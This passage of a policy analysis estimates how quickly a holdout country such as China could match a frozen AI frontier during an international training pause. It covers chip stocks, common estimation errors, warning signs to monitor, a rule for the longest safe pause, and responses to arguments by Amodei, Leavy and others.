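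The conversion also applies to policy goals. Anthropic has argued that stricter export controls and action against distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If the frontier rose 15-fold a year and then stopped, a holdout growing 4.6-fold a year would need roughly 1.8 to 3.6 years to catch up.

Estimates of catch-up time often count only hardware and leave out better algorithms. AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a fivefold gap. IFP's comparison of leading labs gives a 16-fold gap. A holdout that doubled its chips every year and made no other progress would need 2.3 years to close the fivefold gap and four years to close the 16-fold gap. If its algorithms also improved threefold a year, those times would fall to 0.9 and 1.5 years.

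To catch up in three or four months, the holdout would need to have a large cluster already running and a nearly finished model when the pause began, or to steal a model's weights. It couldn't collect the chips, train a model from scratch and test it in that time, however fast its algorithms improved. Estimates of ten years or more usually assume a very high target, almost no research progress, or that China must match the coalition's whole chip industry.

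### Common errors

Imposing that last requirement is a common mistake, because it compares a yearly flow of chips with a target the holdout has to reach only once. Analysts usually express the comparison as a percentage of Nvidia's output. McGuire, for example, calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it making less than half as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that allows ten years to catch up with American chip production. Such figures help in judging who would win a long race or supply the world with AI services. They don't give a date for matching a frozen model, since the holdout can add each year's chips to its existing stock. On the middle path, China's output in 2029 is less than 4% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.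 Yet China's stock passes 7.8 million H100e in January 2030, enough for the middle target without any improvement in algorithms.

The opposite error is to treat one year's output as the entire stock of chips. This makes a holdout look weaker than it is, especially when production has been steady for several years. An estimate probably contains this error if it doesn't mention the chips made in earlier years or how long they last.

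Another mistake is to compare chip speeds given in different number formats. Huawei advertises the Ascend 950 at 2,000 trillion operations a second in the 4-bit FP4 format. Its speed in FP8 is 1,000 trillion, according to Epoch AI, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100. The H100's 16-bit speed is 989 trillion. An analyst who divides Huawei's FP4 figure by Nvidia's 16-bit figure will count each Ascend 950 as two H100s rather than half of one. If a Chinese chip appears to be faster than an H100 in 2026, somebody has probably mixed number formats. If this mistake made the estimate of the whole stock four times too high, the worked case would have a finished model in October 2027, 11 months too early.

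National totals can have the same problem. A comment under ChinaTalk's chip count cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total is about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations and about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones. The higher figure is not far below the 2 million H100e in the estimates used here for China, but the lower one would mean that those estimates are much too high.

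Measuring chips by memory bandwidth can produce a similar overestimate. Epoch calculates that Huawei's 2028 chips will have as much memory bandwidth as 2.8 million H100s, almost three times the number of H100s they will match in arithmetic power. Bandwidth matters for serving models to users, but the training formula uses arithmetic power.

Some calculations leave out the share, f, and so assume that every chip in the country goes into one run. In the worked case this causes another fourfold error and makes the run appear possible almost immediately. At the 5% share in ChinaTalk's demand estimate, the error would be twentyfold. ChinaTalk also points out that training needs the country's best chips, so an average H100e from the national count may be less useful than one in a training cluster.

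The last error is giving a single date. September 2028 is the result of one set of assumptions, several of which could be wrong by a factor of two or more. With the middle target, if output follows the low path, algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, the run gets 5% of the stock, and the chips average 20% of their rated speed, the holdout finishes the model after 6.0 years, around the beginning of 2033. If the holdout instead commits half its chips and copying cuts the target fourfold, it can start on the first day and finish in October 2027. Neither extreme is likely, because each needs several inputs to go the same way. But unless a forecast states the target, the share of chips and the rate of algorithmic progress it assumes, readers can't tell why it gives one month rather than almost any other in those five years.

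## How much lead survives and how long a pause can last

A coalition choosing how long to pause has to plan around the early dates in that range, because a holdout that catches up late does the coalition no harm. It also has to decide what it wants to prevent, because a holdout that matches the frozen frontier would have one model as good as the coalition's best but far fewer chips to run that model or train the next one.

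### One model against a whole industry

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million a year by 2028. Even if Nvidia's output then stopped growing, the company would make about seven times as much computing power in 2030 as Huawei would in Epoch's optimistic scenario, in which Huawei meets ambitious targets for both memory and chip design.

Lennart Heim, who wrote the RAND commentary on how China concentrates its compute, argues that export controls constrain a whole AI industry more than any single training run. He points out that a manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product. Heim compares AI systems to virtual employees whose number depends on the available chips, and in 2025 he thought the United States could employ roughly ten times as many as China.

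If the frontier stays frozen, both sides would eventually run equally capable models, so we can compare them by how many copies each could run. In the central case, China finishes its matching model in early September 2028, when it has about 4 million H100e and a coalition that had kept buying chips would have around 120 million. If the two models need the same compute to run, the coalition could run about 30 copies for every Chinese one. It would also have more money to keep buying chips, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

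The number of copies matters less if a single model can do serious damage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them without human help. A state wouldn't need millions of chips to use such a model against another country's infrastructure. But the coalition would have had an equally good model throughout the pause, and could have used it for defence. Anthropic reports that the Firefox team, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Twenty months of similar work would remove many of the weaknesses a holdout might attack, at least in systems whose owners install the fixes.

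### Keeping or stopping chip production

How much of the hardware lead survives depends on whether the coalition keeps making AI chips during the pause. The table compares the two policies for a pause that begins at the end of 2026. The coalition figures count only Nvidia chips made from 2026 on. Production follows Epoch's forecasts for 2026 and 2028, is interpolated at 48 million H100e for 2027, and stays constant after 2028. As in the estimates for China, 10% of older chips drop out each year.

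| End of year | China, middle path (million H100e) | Coalition, production continues | Ratio to China | Coalition, production stops | Ratio to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.9 | 23 | 12 | 23 | 12 |
| 2027 | 2.9 | 69 | 24 | 21 | 7 |
| 2028 | 4.6 | 162 | 35 | 19 | 4 |
| 2029 | 7.7 | 246 | 32 | 17 | 2.2 |
| 2030 | 13 | 321 | 25 | 15 | 1.2 |

If the coalition keeps making chips, its hardware advantage roughly triples in two years while its models do not improve. If it stops, China's chip stock overtakes the coalition's in spring 2031, or early in 2030 on the high output path. Stopping production would therefore lose the coalition its hardware lead as well as its lead in models.

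The coalition figures are rough. They leave out older Nvidia chips and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, but they include Nvidia chips sold to customers outside the coalition. Demand is a bigger uncertainty, because a lab that couldn't train new models would have less reason to buy chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025. If Nvidia's output in 2027 and 2028 were half of what Epoch expects, the coalition would have about 90 million H100e at the end of 2028, which would still be 20 times China's stock.

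China could also interfere with production. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan warns that Beijing can restrict rare earth exports and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. A cutoff could slow the growth shown in the table, but it would not disable chips the coalition had already installed.

The main argument for stopping production is that fewer chips are easier to monitor. With 162 million H100e in the coalition's data centres, a company that diverted 1% of them could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. With 19 million, the same share would take almost three years.

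### Restarting, and the danger of a sudden jump

A coalition that ended its pause would already have chips installed, so it could produce a new model faster than the holdout could produce its first matching one. Under the same assumptions as before, the coalition would need about six months, with 100 days for training and a little under three months for post-training and testing. There is little evidence on how a lab would perform after a long halt. Researchers might have left, the chips would be busy serving users, and engineers would need to check software that nobody had recently run at full scale. Six months is therefore reasonable only if the labs prepare during the pause.

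The two policies on chip production differ more if the coalition wants a much larger model. Suppose that after two years it plans a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the middle target. At 30% utilisation, the run needs 19.5 million H100e for 100 days. That is 12% of the coalition's stock if production continued, and slightly more than its whole stock if production stopped. New chips would take about three months to make at TSMC and perhaps another three to install, even if the factories had kept their staff and machines ready.

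But the ability to train a much larger model quickly is also an argument against accumulating chips. People who work on AI safety call this ability a compute overhang. During an ordinary race, developers train a series of gradually stronger models and can find problems in one before they build the next. After a pause, they might go straight to a model far stronger than any they had tested.

The coalition's chip stock grows sevenfold in the first two years of the table, so a training run using the same share of the chips would be seven times as large. If researchers also improved their methods threefold a year, the next model would be equivalent to one trained with 63 times the compute. At the frontier's normal pace of 15-fold a year, that is about a year and a half of progress in one step. Two years without a pause would have brought a 225-fold increase, so the frontier would still be behind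 where it would otherwise have been. The objection is therefore to the sudden jump, and it applies even if the pause delays progress overall.

Halting research as well as training would reduce the jump to about sevenfold, or nearly nine months of normal progress. The coalition could also limit how much larger each new run may be than the last, using the same inspectors who enforced the pause. This is probably the best response, because it keeps the chips available without letting a company use them all at once, but it would slow the restart. Splitting a tenfold increase into two steps of about threefold, of six months each, would make the restart take a year instead of six months. Stopping chip production would also make the jump smaller, but the coalition would lose most of its hardware lead.

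### A rule for the length of a pause

The coalition can safely continue a pause only while it still has time to respond to the holdout. In months, the limit is

longest pause = E − (d + c + r)

E is an early but plausible estimate of how many months the holdout needs to catch up. The coalition needs d months to notice the holdout's progress, c months to agree on a response and r months to restart and finish a better model. Subtracting these delays from E gives the date by which the coalition should end or renegotiate the pause. Members could agree to extend it if the holdout has progressed slowly, or they could tighten controls or invite the holdout to join the agreement.

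A reasonable way to choose E is to take the central estimate and change one or two important inputs in the holdout's favour. The central estimate alone leaves too little margin, since the holdout might well be faster. But if the coalition used the earliest conceivable date, it could never pause, because a holdout that stole a model's weights would match the frontier almost immediately.

In the worked case, the pause begins on 1 January 2027 and the target is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the holdout commits half of its chips to the run instead of a quarter, it can start preparing in June 2027 and finish its model in March 2028, 14.6 months after the pause begins. If the coalition needs two months to notice, two to decide and six to restart, its response takes ten months. The pause can then last at most 14.6 − 10 = 4.6 months, so the members would have to end or renegotiate it by mid-May 2027.

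The two months for noticing and the two for deciding are illustrative. Governments might take far longer to agree, and each extra month shortens the pause by a month. The next table uses the same figures but changes what the coalition wants to stay ahead of.

| Event the coalition wants to stay ahead of | E (months) | Response (months) | Longest pause (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching model, with half the chips and a fourfold saving from copying | 9 | 10 | None |
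| Matching model, with half the chips | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Matching model, central case | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Model ten times beyond the frontier, with half the chips | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| The same, after the coalition stops making chips | 32 | 17 | 15 |

The last two rows are for a coalition that mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and can accept a holdout reaching the frozen frontier but not going far past it. Such a coalition could pause for almost two years. In the final row, it pools a third of its chips for one run but still needs about 13 months to train and finish a model at that level. Stopping chip production therefore shortens its possible pause by about seven months.

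Limiting the size of each step after the restart also reduces how long the pause can last. If the coalition spread the tenfold increase over two models, the limit would fall from 22 months to 16.

The coalition could keep renewing the pause, instead of setting a final date, if it could respond quickly enough once a suitable cluster appeared. The holdout needs about nine months from starting to install chips to finishing a model, so the coalition would have to notice the installation, decide and restart within that time. In the example its response takes ten months, but agreeing in advance on what would trigger a restart could save the extra month. This approach fails if the coalition can't reliably detect the cluster or if the holdout can use chips that are already running.

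### What to watch for

Some warning signs appear more than a year before a matching model is finished, and others appear only once it is done. The table gives approximate warning times for a 100-day training run.

| Sign of progress | Warning before a matching model |
|---|---|
| Purchases of lithography and other chipmaking tools | More than a year |
| HBM wafer starts | About 14 months |
| Installation of a large cluster | About 9 months |
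| Model scores | None |

HBM wafer starts are a useful early sign as long as memory limits China's chip output. The 14 months from wafer start to finished model combine Epoch's five-month lag from wafer to chip with nine months for making the model. But wafer starts are a poor measure of how much usable memory a factory makes, as CXMT's low yields show. They also leave out smuggled HBM and chips that use slower memory.

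A wafer count could also make China's progress look too fast. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from about threefold to ninefold, so the gap in total computing power only halves, from about 200-fold to 100-fold.

Purchases of chipmaking tools give more warning but are harder to interpret. Besi, the leading maker of one kind of machine for bonding dies together, got 45% of its sales from China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Huawei will need this kind of bonding for LogicFolding, but not in AI chips before 2030, and Chinese firms also use it to make flash memory. EV Group, which makes another important bonding machine, is private and publishes no financial results.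 Orders for lithography machines are also hard to interpret, since a factory might be stockpiling them or buying them for less advanced chips. Once a coalition banned sales, its companies' order books would stop being informative, because China would be using machines from domestic makers, whose output is much harder for outsiders to track.

Large clusters are probably the best basis for a decision. In the worked example with half the chips, the run uses about 1.2 million H100e, equal to the capacity of 14 data centres the size of Horinger. Supplying that much compute with Ascend 950DTs would take about 4 gigawatts before cooling. Satellites could see construction on that scale, and power connections would provide a second source of evidence. But the outside of a building doesn't show which chips are in it or whether they are working. A site that serves users, such as DeepSeek's planned cluster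 in Inner Mongolia, looks much like one for training. The holdout could also spread the run across many ordinary sites, or train for 300 days on a third as many chips.

Model scores confirm what a holdout has achieved, but they arrive too late to meet the response times in the rule. A developer can also keep its best model secret or tune a weaker one to public tests, and private tests would help only if the coalition had access to the model. A high score might also come mostly from copying the frozen models, which would make it weak evidence of whether the holdout could go further.

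The coalition therefore shouldn't restart training because of one signal. Rising HBM production alone would justify an early review. A large cluster full of chips from the same production line would be a much stronger reason to prepare for a restart, and could also give the coalition something specific to raise with the holdout before ending the pause.

### Pacing without a halt

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes something milder than a pause and says explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He wants outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, then an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the pace of progress, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety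 work.

He also wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. NDTV reports that he asked policymakers to withhold advanced chips from China and crack down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation.

These aims are compatible if the controls work. In the worked case, the frontier normally rises 15-fold a year while an isolated holdout rises 4.6-fold. The coalition could slow down to 4.6-fold a year without letting the gap shrink. Two years of normal progress would then take about three years and seven months, which gives Amodei an extra 19 months. But if the holdout kept its foreign chips and access to American models, it could grow faster than 4.6-fold a year, and the coalition would lose part of its lead by slowing down that much.

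In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a good argument against an open-ended pause that leaves China out, but a weak one against a halt of a few months, because an isolated China would need 20 months in the central case just to reach the frozen frontier. The catch-up estimate has no bearing on his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

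The delays Amodei describes are much shorter than the pauses in the table. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China.

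A company that delays this long may lose its place among American labs, but the delay has little effect on the national lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If every leading lab had delayed for six weeks, an isolated holdout would have closed only about an eighth of its gap in the central case.

### A larger lead and the case against slowing down

Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible, but argues in *2028* that to secure it, governments would have to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and its servicing, and prevent distillation. According to a study Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector with tighter limits on Chinese access, which is close to the 12-fold ratio in the table for the end of 2026.

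Anthropic doesn't derive the 12 to 24 months from a model, and it would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. But the range is plausible if the controls succeed. It corresponds to catch-up times of 1.8 to 3.6 years. After subtracting ten months for a response, the coalition could pause for about one to three years. The policies Anthropic recommends for staying ahead would therefore also make a long pause safer, although Amodei opposes one. They would help most if governments adopted them before the pause, since chips that China had already bought would stay in China.

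Critics see any slowdown as a mistake. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win the AI race by owning the open-weight models that others build on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of doing either. He writes that China already leads in open-weight models and that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

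Leavy's concern about open-weight models is who supplies the world with them, so a date for matching the frontier can't settle it. American companies could release the weights of existing models during a pause, unless the coalition forbade it for safety reasons. His concern about superintelligence does depend on timing. The coalition would still be ahead in most cases after a five-month halt, but probably not after a five-year one.

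President Trump has also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Yet he has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, though Beijing has so far avoided buying them. Selling three million H200s, the number McGuire considers, would bring the central catch-up date forward by about six and a half months. Those sales would shorten the American lead by far more than a six-week delay at every American lab.

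### Slowing alone or with China

Other writers think the United States has enough room to slow down without an agreement, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* and 80,000 Hours both make this case, and *America First* offers it as speculation. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, especially when judged by China's ability to push the frontier much further itself.

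The calculation supports this view for moderate slowdowns. It also supports Zvi's distinction between matching the frontier and advancing it, since the coalition can pause for more than twice as long if it only wants to keep the holdout from advancing the frontier. But it doesn't support a long unilateral halt. Without allies, the United States would have less control over Dutch lithography machines, Japanese tools and Korean memory, and the holdout might make more chips. Labs in allied countries could also keep training, in which case the frontier wouldn't be frozen.

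In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead in AI would achieve, and on which capabilities the country should lead, by how much and for how long. He also doubts that a small advantage in models would automatically give a country military dominance, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. A government can use catch-up estimates to gauge how long a lead in one model might last, but it still has to judge how much that lead is worth.

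If the halt were indefinite, the holdout would eventually catch up unless its research almost stopped. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and Casar says that slowing down isn't enough. Such a ban would have to include China or rely on stronger measures than chip controls. MIRI's draft agreement includes China in the coalition for this reason. The length of the pause would then depend much more on whether each side could verify that the other had stopped than on how fast China could make chips.

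China's state-run Global Times called the proposal in Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and to exclude China from global governance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls. Those controls make a pause safer for the coalition, but they would also make it look to Beijing like an effort to keep China behind.

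China's incentive to join the pause depends on what it expects the coalition to do if it stays out. If it thinks the coalition will stay paused regardless, it can keep training and match the frontier in perhaps 20 months. If it expects the coalition to restart with 35 times as many chips as soon as a large Chinese cluster appears, staying out is less attractive. A credible threat to restart therefore gives the coalition bargaining power, which would be greatest early in the pause, before China had a matching model. But China would also want assurance that the accumulated chips would stay idle or under inspection if it agreed to stop, because an agreement that froze its models below the frontier while letting American companies prepare for a restart would offer it very little.
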